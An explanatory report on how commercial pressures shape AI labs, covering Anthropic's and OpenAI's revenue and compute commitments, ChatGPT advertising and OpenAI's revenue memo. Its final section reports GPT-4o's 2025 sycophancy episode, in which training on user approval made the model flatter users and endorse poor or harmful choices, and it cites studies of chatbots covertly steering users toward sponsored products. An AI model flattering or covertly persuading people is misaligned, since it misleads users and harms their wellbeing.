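# How commercial incentives shape the products and partnerships of AI labs

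## How AI labs earn money and what they have promised to spend

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google and makes Gemini. Training and running these models takes a great deal of computing power (compute), mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Google can pay for it with profits from its other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and during 2025 and 2026 both made plans to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth over the following years. Their customers made few commitments of that length. Disputes about why a lab launched a product early, held back a model or courted a particular customer are often about how much this imbalance influenced the decision.

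### Where the revenue comes from

The most familiar source of revenue is the subscription, where a person or an office pays a fixed monthly fee for ChatGPT or Claude. Under usage-based pricing, a business connects its own software to the model and pays for the amount of text or work the model processes. OpenAI has also begun to sell advertising in ChatGPT, which brings in revenue from users who don't pay. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell the labs' models to their own customers and keep part of the price.

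Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from services billed by usage in the first nine months of 2026, and $6.9 billion from subscriptions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Sacra, an analyst site, counts more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September. Together they supplied 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic puts its net revenue retention at about 900%. This means existing customers spend about nine times what they spent a year earlier, though they could also cut that spending quickly.

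Labs often quote annualised revenue, or run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, for example one month's sales times twelve. For a growing company, this figure is well above the money it has collected. It also depends on how the company counts sales through partners. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a lab's model, and the cloud company passes on $70. Under gross accounting the lab reports $100 of revenue and a $30 cost, while under net accounting it reports $70 of revenue. The profit is the same either way, but the gross revenue figure is over 40% higher. Which method applies depends on what accountants call the principal-versus-agent question. A company that controls the service until the customer receives it is the principal and books the full price, while an agent books only its share. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to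 the Punch* predicted that regulators and large investors would examine this question closely.

OpenAI's reported revenue in the autumn of 2026 depended heavily on how it was calculated. In September many outlets put its annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios then reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), that someone had adjusted the number upward to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does, and that the figure on OpenAI's usual method was about $50 billion. The correction came at an awkward time because investors were treating the company's numbers as a measure of demand for advanced AI generally, as Rao (2026) also notes in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*. The $50 billion is an annualised rate, not a full year's revenue. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise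 run rate doubled’*, reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and expected about $35 billion for the whole of 2026. OpenAI's $50 billion is also not directly comparable with Anthropic's run rate, because OpenAI's figure is net and Anthropic's is gross.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A compute commitment is a contract to buy computing power in future years. Many are "take-or-pay", meaning the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. Outsiders could only guess at the size of Anthropic's commitments until October 26, 2026, when the company published its prospectus (Form S-1), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.

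Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, compares the company's revenue with its spending commitments. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from business customers who pay by usage. Much of its revenue is not covered by long-term contracts, and customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion from four suppliers: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Chip leases brought the total to as much as $750 billion.

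By comparison, Anthropic's customers had signed for about $10.8 billion of future revenue as of June. Accountants call this figure remaining performance obligations, or sales under contract that the company has yet to deliver. Anthropic's cloud purchases alone are about 44 times as large. That ratio is alarming but a little unfair, because the purchases stretch over many years and the $10.8 billion includes almost nothing from customers who pay by use and have never signed a minimum, however much they go on to spend. The ratio is a measure of who carries the risk if demand drops. Anthropic told investors that to meet the commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," and that it expected its growth rate to decline.

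A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) raised the total again, to $895.4 billion. The earlier figure of $750 billion was a partial count because the October version had left the overall total blank. The new figure also includes deals that Anthropic signed after September 30 and leases that have not yet started, so the increase does not mean that Anthropic signed $145 billion of contracts in a week.

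| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Future cloud purchases from major partners (October 26) | Kahn |
| Up to $750 billion | The same, plus leases on chips (October 26) | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (November 2) | Rijo |
| $213.8 billion | The part of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic can end, or that depends on conditions | EconoTimes |
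| $150–175 billion | Estimated payments under deals with no fixed dollar amount, outside the $895.4 billion | EconoTimes |
| $10.8 billion | Future sales that customers have contracted for (June 30) | Kahn |

These are the November 2 figures. Anthropic amended the filing again on November 17, in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Of the $895.4 billion Anthropic has committed to spend, about half ($447.5 billion) is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months from September 30, 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that rate. If revenue stayed at that level, the coming year's commitments would consume all of it, leaving nothing for salaries.

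Anthropic's sales have grown, and it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In November Anthropic (2026) completed its offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion of stock, though the prospectus provided for existing shareholders to sell some of it and keep those proceeds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, even calls the company profitable, with $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half. On this view the net losses are an accounting matter, because as Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of notes that convert into its shares, and the company had to book the increase as a cost. The third quarter supports this view, since $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss came from such revaluations.

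Anthropic's operating figures are a better guide to the pressure it faces. They went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic gave two main reasons: $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations, and $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which costs far more than the same capacity under a long contract. Sacra calculates that revenue per dollar of compute and infrastructure spending fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Contract discounts and price cuts on new models also reduced the quarter's growth by about $600 million. The higher price of short-term compute gives a lab that runs short of capacity a good reason to sign even longer contracts, which add to its fixed costs.

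### OpenAI's plan and its losses

OpenAI had not published a prospectus by early December 2026, so its numbers come from leaked presentations and people who have seen its accounts, and are somewhat less trustworthy than Anthropic's. In February it told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030, which it presented as a moderation of earlier plans. A July presentation, which OpenAI prepared for a computing deal and the Financial Times obtained, gave a figure of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, calculates a rise of roughly 43% but notes that the February number covered "compute" and the July one "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the gap may be a change of definition. Both numbers are plans rather than sums of signed contracts, so subtracting them from Anthropic's $895.4 billion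 would not show which company is more exposed.

The July presentation projected a cash burn (cash spent minus cash received) of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, down from about $305 billion in a May forecast. The projected burn fell even though planned spending rose, because partners finance much of the construction. The July forecast also assumes revenue of $350 billion in 2030, nearly ten times the 2026 level.

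By December, OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, some 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, even with revenue tripling to about $105 billion, according to reporting by The Information that Dina summarises. Its operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so it spent about $2.35 for every dollar it earned, while Anthropic spent about $1.03. OpenAI was also struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, and borrowing is expensive for it because it has no rating from the major credit agencies.

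### A price squeeze in round numbers

Each year, an imaginary lab must pay $60 billion for compute, whether or not it uses it, and $20 billion in other costs. It sells 100 billion units of model work at $1 each, which uses all its capacity. Its revenue is $100 billion, leaving a surplus of $20 billion.

A rival now offers a similar model for 30% less, and the lab matches the price. Revenue drops to $70 billion, costs stay at $80 billion, and the surplus becomes a $10 billion loss. The result is the same if the lab keeps its price but customers use 30% less, because its compute contract is fixed. If the compute bill had fallen with usage, to $42 billion, the lab would still have a surplus of $8 billion.

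Growth may not rescue it either. To get back to $100 billion at the lower price, the lab must sell about 43 billion more units, and it has no capacity left. Suppose short-term compute costs 90 cents a unit, against 60 cents under the long contracts. Every extra unit then sells for 70 cents and loses 20, and the total loss grows to about $19 billion. (Real labs keep finding ways to get more work out of the same chips, which is one reason prices fall at all. The example leaves this out.)

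The lab can respond to the $10 billion loss by raising prices, adding advertising or closing a product. A price increase of about 14% would close the gap if no customers left, but those who pay by use can leave at any time. Advertising earns money from free users whom the lab already serves on capacity it has already paid for. Closing a product saves almost nothing on its own, because the compute bill stays the same, so it helps only when the lab can give the freed chips to customers who will spend more. A lab is therefore likely to close products when it is short of compute, but doing so is a poor response to a lack of customers.

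Of these options, launching sooner affects safety most directly. If a new model would bring in $12 billion a year, each month of further testing costs the lab $1 billion in revenue, and more if a rival wins the customers first. Finally, the lab can borrow or sell shares. This gives it more time, but interest is another fixed cost, and new investors will want growth. Kahn notes that Anthropic has also been offering businesses lower rates if they sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts move some of the risk back to the customer but reduce Anthropic's margin.

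### Whether safety pays

People who accept all of these numbers still disagree about how the finances affect safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes a market failure in which many of the harms fall on third parties. When someone uses an image model to make fake intimate pictures of a person, the harm falls on that person rather than on the company or its customer. Companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harm that is diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace. Competition makes this worse, since a lab that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. On this account, firms will underinvest in safety even if everyone who works there means well.

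The opposing claim is that safety helps AI labs sell their products. A bank that lets an AI agent into its systems suffers directly if the agent leaks client data or deletes records, so it will pay more for a model that behaves predictably and a supplier with a reputation for caution. Large buyers have the leverage to insist on this. Anthropic's revenue is insecure because customers can easily leave, but that also lets them punish the company for a bad failure.

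The argument that business buyers push labs toward safety is a good one for reliability, data security and obedience to instructions, because the buyer suffers when these fail. It is much weaker for risks such as a stranger using a model to help build a weapon, or a model escaping its developer's control, because a bank has no more reason than anybody else to pay for protection against those. Bengio and colleagues also point out that developers know what problems came up in testing and how their models did on internal evaluations, while outsiders often do not. A customer who cannot check a lab's caution may end up paying only for a reputation for caution, which costs the lab less to produce. Profit can therefore help safety for some risks and harm it for others within the same company, so a general verdict on its effect is of little use in judging a particular decision.

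### Four tests of motive

When companies can give a more attractive reason for a decision than a commercial one, they usually do, and critics rarely believe it. Four comparisons help to distinguish the commercial reasons from the more attractive ones.

A company may tell investors and staff something different from what it tells the public. If a lab cites safety in a public announcement but a lack of chips in an internal message, the internal message usually deserves more weight because people will act on it. OpenAI's memo to staff on revenue is useful for this reason. A prospectus is useful because US law punishes false statements in it, but it can still be slanted, since lawyers include every risk they can think of and the company wants to sell shares. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus played down how much the company would give up for safety.

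Timing can also suggest why a lab made a decision. A decision made days after a rival's launch or the loss of a customer looks more commercially motivated than one made days after a worrying test result. But timing alone is weak evidence, because labs release products and raise money so often that almost any date will be close to some commercial event.

The cost of the decision is stronger evidence. A costly signal is an act that shows what a company values because a company with other values would not find it worthwhile. Any benefit has to be subtracted from the cost. Suppose a lab holds back a model that could earn $1 billion a month. If the lab had the chips to serve the model, it gave up that money, and its announcement is convincing because a lab that cared only about profit would probably have launched. If it was short of chips and could not have served the customers anyway, holding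 back cost it almost nothing and may have brought it valuable press coverage, so the same announcement is almost no evidence of its values.

It also helps to compare a lab's choice with what rivals did under the same pressure. If every lab facing a shortage makes the same choice, the shortage explains it rather than the character of any one company, but if one lab chooses differently, the others had an alternative. The comparison needs some care because the pressure is rarely equal. A lab that lost $13.5 billion in a quarter has less room to turn a customer away than one that lost $567 million.

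## Advertising in ChatGPT and OpenAI's revenue targets

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at Harvard that he found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and thought of advertising as a "last resort" for the company. By June 2025 he had softened, saying on OpenAI's podcast that he wasn't totally against ads, though changing the model's answers to suit whoever paid most would destroy people's trust. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would sell ads in ChatGPT.

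ChatGPT's large free audience explains much of the change, because free users bring in almost no revenue without ads. About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, but only about 100 million pay for a subscription, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*.

### From the announcement to $1 billion

Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, set out the company's advertising plan on January 16 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The stated reason was that ads would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. On the same day, OpenAI brought ChatGPT Go, an $8-a-month subscription, to the United States. Ads appear to logged-in adults on the free tier and on Go, so some paying customers see them too. The more expensive Plus and Pro subscriptions have no ads, and neither do the versions for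 businesses and schools.

Two further OpenAI posts show that the expansion was quick: *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which the company updated as it added countries, and *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| February 9 | Test begins in the United States |
| March 26 | OpenAI announces pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| May | Ads Manager opens, so that smaller businesses can buy ads themselves |
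| August 11 | OpenAI reports launches in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea |
| August 31 | OpenAI reports $1 billion of annualised ad revenue and ads in over 40 countries |

OpenAI said 203 days after launch that its advertising business had reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days. That rate is about $83 million a month.

The latest figure for ChatGPT's annualised ad revenue is $3 billion, but the pre-holiday figure of $2 billion is a safer guide. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave both figures in early December, after the Cyber Monday sales of November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). She warned that the higher one extrapolates from a single peak day, as InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026)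 reports. That means OpenAI sold roughly $8 million of ads on one of the best shopping days of the year. The $2 billion rate is about 4% of OpenAI's total annualised revenue and equals $1.67 a year for each weekly user, compared with the $96 a Go subscriber pays.

It is less clear whether the ads work for the businesses that buy them. Days before the August announcement, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI offered the example of an online shop that made three dollars in sales for every dollar it spent on ads over 28 days, but this is a single advertiser that OpenAI chose. Rapid growth in the first year may come mostly from companies trying something new, which will only become clear when they decide whether to renew.

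### How an ad reaches a user

Suppose a free-tier user asks for a dinner recipe. ChatGPT writes its answer, and a separate system looks for an ad that matches the topic, such as one for a meal kit or grocery delivery service. It can also use past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories of the user, and ads the user has clicked on or hidden. How much of this it uses depends on the country and the user's settings. If it finds a match, the ad appears below the answer, labeled "sponsored" and separated from it by a visible border.

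Users can dismiss an ad, ask why they are seeing it, delete their ad data and turn off personalisation. On the free tier they can also refuse ads, but then they get fewer messages a day.

OpenAI doesn't show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. It also keeps ads away from sensitive or regulated subjects, such as health, mental health and politics. These exclusions probably cost it significant revenue, since people often ask chatbots about their health and drug companies advertise heavily in the United States. But they also protect OpenAI from lawsuits and bad publicity, so they are only moderate evidence that it puts users first.

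Advertisers can't read ChatGPT conversations, but they receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks. In February, OpenAI described the ad system mainly as a way of finding the most relevant ad. The system has since become more elaborate. By the end of August, advertisers in most campaigns paid by the click or bid for a particular outcome, such as a purchase. OpenAI measures outcomes partly with a "pixel", a piece of code on the advertiser's website that reports what visitors do there. By then it had also added "custom audiences", which in online advertising usually means that a business uploads a list of people it wants to reach or avoid. These changes mean OpenAI earns more when a conversation ends in a sale, which was less true when it simply looked for the most relevant ad.

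### The principles and the objections to them

OpenAI published five principles with its January announcement. Advertising has to support the company's mission by making AI more accessible. Ads don't influence answers. OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them user data. Users control how OpenAI uses their data and can always pay for a version without ads. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it promised to "prioritize user trust and user experience over revenue."

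Outsiders can easily check some of these promises, such as whether ads are labeled and whether an ad-free subscription exists. It is much harder to tell why a model recommended one kind of product over another, or what OpenAI's engineers were trying to increase when they changed the model. On these points the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's word. In March the company reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that dismissal rates were low, and in August it described similar measures as strong, but neither post gave numbers.

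The wording also leaves OpenAI room to make the ads much more intrusive without breaking any of its five principles. The company described the bans on ads near health and politics, and on ads for minors, as rules for the test, and they are not among the principles. It planned "to start" with ads below the answer, and by August it was exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT.

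Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the test began and explained why in a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit* (2026). She argues that people told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had nothing to sell them, and that ads built on this material could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect. Hitzig doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself, and she accepts that AI is expensive to run. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but thought later ones might not, because the company was building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules. By her account, Facebook also began by promising users control of their data, then abandoned those promises as its advertising grew.

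Google's founders wrote in 1998 that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be biased toward advertisers, but they later built the largest advertising business in the world. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat Google's rise, though he doubts that the two cases are really the same.

The comparison with Google and Facebook is good evidence about incentives but weaker evidence about what OpenAI will do. OpenAI gets most of its money from subscriptions and business customers, and would lose some of those customers if people stopped trusting ChatGPT's answers. Facebook had no comparable revenue outside advertising. But this incentive to protect trust weakens as advertising's share of revenue grows, and OpenAI is trying hard to increase that share. Hitzig's argument doesn't depend on anyone breaking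 a promise in 2026, so the company's good behaviour in the first year does little to refute it.

OpenAI's best defence of ads is that the alternatives are worse for people with little money. Without ads, it would have to limit free use more tightly or subsidise it from other customers. One of Hitzig's proposals was such a subsidy, in which businesses that profit from AI would help pay for everyone else's access. That would be difficult for OpenAI, which already loses billions of dollars a quarter. If access is really the purpose of ads, some of the revenue should fund higher limits for free users, which outsiders can track.

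### Anthropic's promise

On February 4, 2026, days before the American test started, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would stay free of ads, with no sponsored links beside conversations and no product placement in answers. Its main argument was that ads would change an assistant's incentives. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant with no ads only has to work out what might help, while one that depends on advertising has a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. Anthropic argued that even ads kept apart from the answers would give a company a reason to want people to spend more time in the chat.

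Anthropic bought commercials around the Super Bowl in which a chatbot interrupts its advice to pitch a product. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called them funny but dishonest, saying OpenAI would never run ads that way. His objection had some basis, since OpenAI had promised weeks earlier to keep ads out of answers. He also said that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI has to serve people who can't pay.

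The promise not to show ads cost Anthropic very little, because it earns most of its revenue from business customers and has far fewer casual users than OpenAI. If it could show ads to 100 million people and earned the same $1.67 a year from each, it would bring in about $170 million, or 0.25% of its sales at the third-quarter rate. The promise also set Anthropic apart from its largest rival before one of the biggest television audiences of the year. It is therefore a weak signal of Anthropic's values, though the argument about incentives may still be right. Anthropic also left open the possibility of changing its decision, saying it would be open about its reasons if it ever had to revisit it.

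### What happens when the ad is in the answer

Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Talk Back*, tested the arrangement that both companies say they reject. They built a chatbot that put personalised product ads in its replies and divided 179 participants among different versions of it. Participants had trouble noticing the ads and preferred the replies with hidden ads. They could click on a disclosure to learn about the advertising, but they tended to ignore it and ask the chatbot itself to change their ad settings.

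In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how a chatbot's promotion of sponsored products affects what people choose. Across two experiments, 2,012 participants picked an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a conversation with one of five leading models. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With search, about 22% of people chose a sponsored book, close to chance. When the model was instructed to persuade, about 61% did. Most people didn't realise that the chatbot was steering them, and a "sponsored" label made no significant difference.

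Neither experiment tested OpenAI's advertising system, and their results don't show that a labelled box under an answer has the same effect on people's choices. If anything, they support OpenAI's decision to keep ads separate from answers. But they also show that this separation gives up a lot of revenue, because an advertiser would pay far more for a format that nearly triples how often people choose its product than for a box that people scroll past. Labels, the usual remedy, may do little when the model itself promotes the product. People are easily persuaded to take a free book, so the effect on a costly purchase could be much smaller.

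### The missed target and the staff memo

OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $40 billion in August to about $50 billion in October, according to the Chinese finance site 东方财富网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO前紧急变阵* (2026). It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter, which implies a target of around $62 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported this on December 3, and shares in AI companies fell. Advertising revenue at a $2 billion annual rate would have to grow about sevenfold to close that gap.

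*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that the Journal's sources partly blamed the stall in revenue on the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI made things worse by undercharging for the model during its first week because of a billing error. But GPT-6.2 came out on November 17, so it can't explain why sales were already flat in October. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives a simpler reason from insiders, that customers hadn't increased their spending. OpenAI answered that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. That can also be true, since the quarter ended in September, before the stall.

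On the day of the Journal's report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sent staff a memo, which Bloomberg obtained and Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*. Brockman wrote that "time-discounted revenue" would replace the number of weekly users as the company's main measure. He called user numbers "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue". He said staff should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and most projects should aim at about six months, because "two years is an eternity in AI". He made exceptions for long-term work such as drug development, and for keeping OpenAI's reasoning models among the best.

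Discounting is a standard way to compare money that arrives at different times. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $110 due next year is worth $100 today. Discounting divides an amount due in *t* years by (1 + *r*) to the power *t*, where *r* is the annual rate. Suppose OpenAI has one free team, which could build either a tool for banks that would bring in $100 million after one year or a tutoring product that would bring in $130 million after three.

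| Discount rate | Tool for banks | Tutoring product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90.9 million | $97.7 million |
| 30% | $76.9 million | $59.2 million |

The team should build the tutoring product if it uses the lower discount rate and the tool for banks if it uses the higher one. The two products have equal time-discounted revenue at a rate of about 14%. The phrase "time-discounted revenue" therefore gives little guidance without a discount rate, and the published parts of the memo don't give one. Brockman's remark about two years suggests a high rate.

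The move away from counting users may matter more. Under the old measure, a free feature that attracted 30 million new weekly users would be a major success. At $1.67 of advertising revenue per user, it would bring in about $50 million a year, half as much as the tool for banks. Advertising is Brockman's "second step", and it is still small. Brockman openly accepted that "prioritizing revenue means we'll sometimes build for people and companies who can pay", a line that *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026) highlights for corporate buyers. Everyone else would get the new ability later. OpenAI is keeping the free tier and still plans to add users.

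The memo is an instruction to staff, which makes it strong evidence of how OpenAI intends to choose products from now on. It is somewhat weaker evidence than a memo that nobody expected to leak, because OpenAI hopes to list its shares in 2027 and a message about discipline and revenue would also appeal to future investors. The memo can't show why OpenAI launched ads ten months earlier, and it doesn't identify any product that the company closed or rushed for the sake of revenue. The timing also proves little, because although management would have known about the shortfall before the newspapers did, Brockman's stated reason was the closer scrutiny that comes with being a public company.

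Brockman also told staff to welcome the pressures of running a disciplined business but to "resist those which get in the way of the mission", as Faisal quotes him. In the published passages he gives no example of such a pressure and doesn't say who would decide which ones to resist. The instruction could apply to safety work, free access or the advertising principles. Without a rule, an employee who wants to turn down revenue has to argue from a general statement against a colleague who can cite a revenue figure.

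OpenAI's advertising decisions will be a good test of its January promise to put trust above revenue. Suppose a more intrusive ad format would earn $100 million now but lose $150 million in subscriptions three years later, as people came to trust ChatGPT less. At a 10% discount rate, that loss is equivalent to $113 million today, so OpenAI should reject the format on commercial grounds. At 30%, it is equivalent to only $68 million, so the format makes financial sense and the promise is the only reason to reject it.

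## GPT-4o, flattery and user retention

A chatbot company earns more from people who keep coming back, because they are more likely to subscribe and, now that ChatGPT carries ads, they see more ads there. In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model, that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model exploits people's quirks to win their approval, often through flattery or agreement, without improving its answers.

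### The April 2025 update

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days and attributed the problem to an overemphasis on short-term user feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on May 2 and described the training and review in more detail.

To train a new version, OpenAI gives the model prompts, scores its replies with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past chats, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together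 they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's review before release gave mixed results. The model generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, and in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and a week later described this as "the wrong call".

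OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had seen problems with the model's behavior. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Withdrawing the update embarrassed OpenAI somewhat but probably cost it little money, since it had an older version ready and users were complaining about the new one. OpenAI said that in future it would treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Keeping that promise could be more expensive, because it means sometimes holding back a model that users like.

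### How rewarding approval produces flattery

People can usually tell at once whether a reply is pleasant, but they may need months to find out whether it was good advice. After the update, one user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

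Suppose the model produces two replies to the café question during training. One warns that few people would pay for soggy cereal, and the other praises the user's originality. The main reward signal gives the honest reply 8 out of 10 and the flattering one 6. The signal from user ratings reverses these scores. The total reward is a weighted average of the two. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

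| Weight on the main signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (before the update) | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 58% (after one change) | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| 46% (after two changes) | 6.9 | 7.1 |

The honest reply still wins with only one of the changes, so engineers who test each change separately see no problem. When both are made, the flattering reply wins and training makes similar replies more common. The same thing happens with questions about people's essays, relationships and health, and the model learns a general habit of telling people what they want to hear, without anyone at the company having to want or notice it.

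An A/B test is a poor check on this kind of mistake, because a model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will do well in a test that counts them. The good A/B result in April therefore mostly measured the same signal that had caused the problem. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, but OpenAI gave it less weight because it was subjective.

### The version that brought people back

In its two accounts of the decision to launch, OpenAI did not say whether the new model made people use ChatGPT more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that it did. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. Four employees told the Times that in A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible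 for ChatGPT's tone objected that it went too far in prolonging conversations and validating the user.

OpenAI's account and the employees' account are compatible. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it measures in A/B tests, and users returning more often would count as one of the "positive signals" it cites. But someone who read only the company's account would think it had just trusted its users' opinions too much. The employees add that the flattering model was also better for business, and that the people who chose it could see this.

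Ratings probably produced most of GPT-4o's flattery, and the user return figures then made it harder to reject. The training signal OpenAI has described came from ratings, while managers used the return figures later to choose between finished versions. Picking one version out of eight conveys only as much information as three yes-or-no decisions, far less than the ratings that shaped the model in training. The use of return figures therefore doesn't show that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to be addictive.

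OpenAI's choice of what to restore is better evidence of its priorities. It went back to a March version called GG and told users it was more balanced. GG was more balanced than HH, but it was also one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding over earlier versions. Going back further would have meant giving up those gains, which would have been a credible sign that OpenAI cared more about users' welfare than about its position against rivals.

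Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT since March, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Cases like these can't establish how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, because some of its many users would have had one anyway.

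### Measuring flattery and its effects

Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In one of two experiments with 1,604 participants, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

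The experiments measured what people said they would do, whereas OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people came back. Their agreement is fairly good evidence that flattery helps a chatbot keep its users, at least in the short run, although OpenAI hasn't published its figures and HH differed from the other candidates in more than flattery. The loud complaints about HH suggest that flattery can drive people away when they notice it.

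In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also studied heavy use, surveying more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and following 981 people who used it daily for a month. Those who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them. But a company trying to increase daily use will count its heaviest users as successes, even though some of them are among the worst off.

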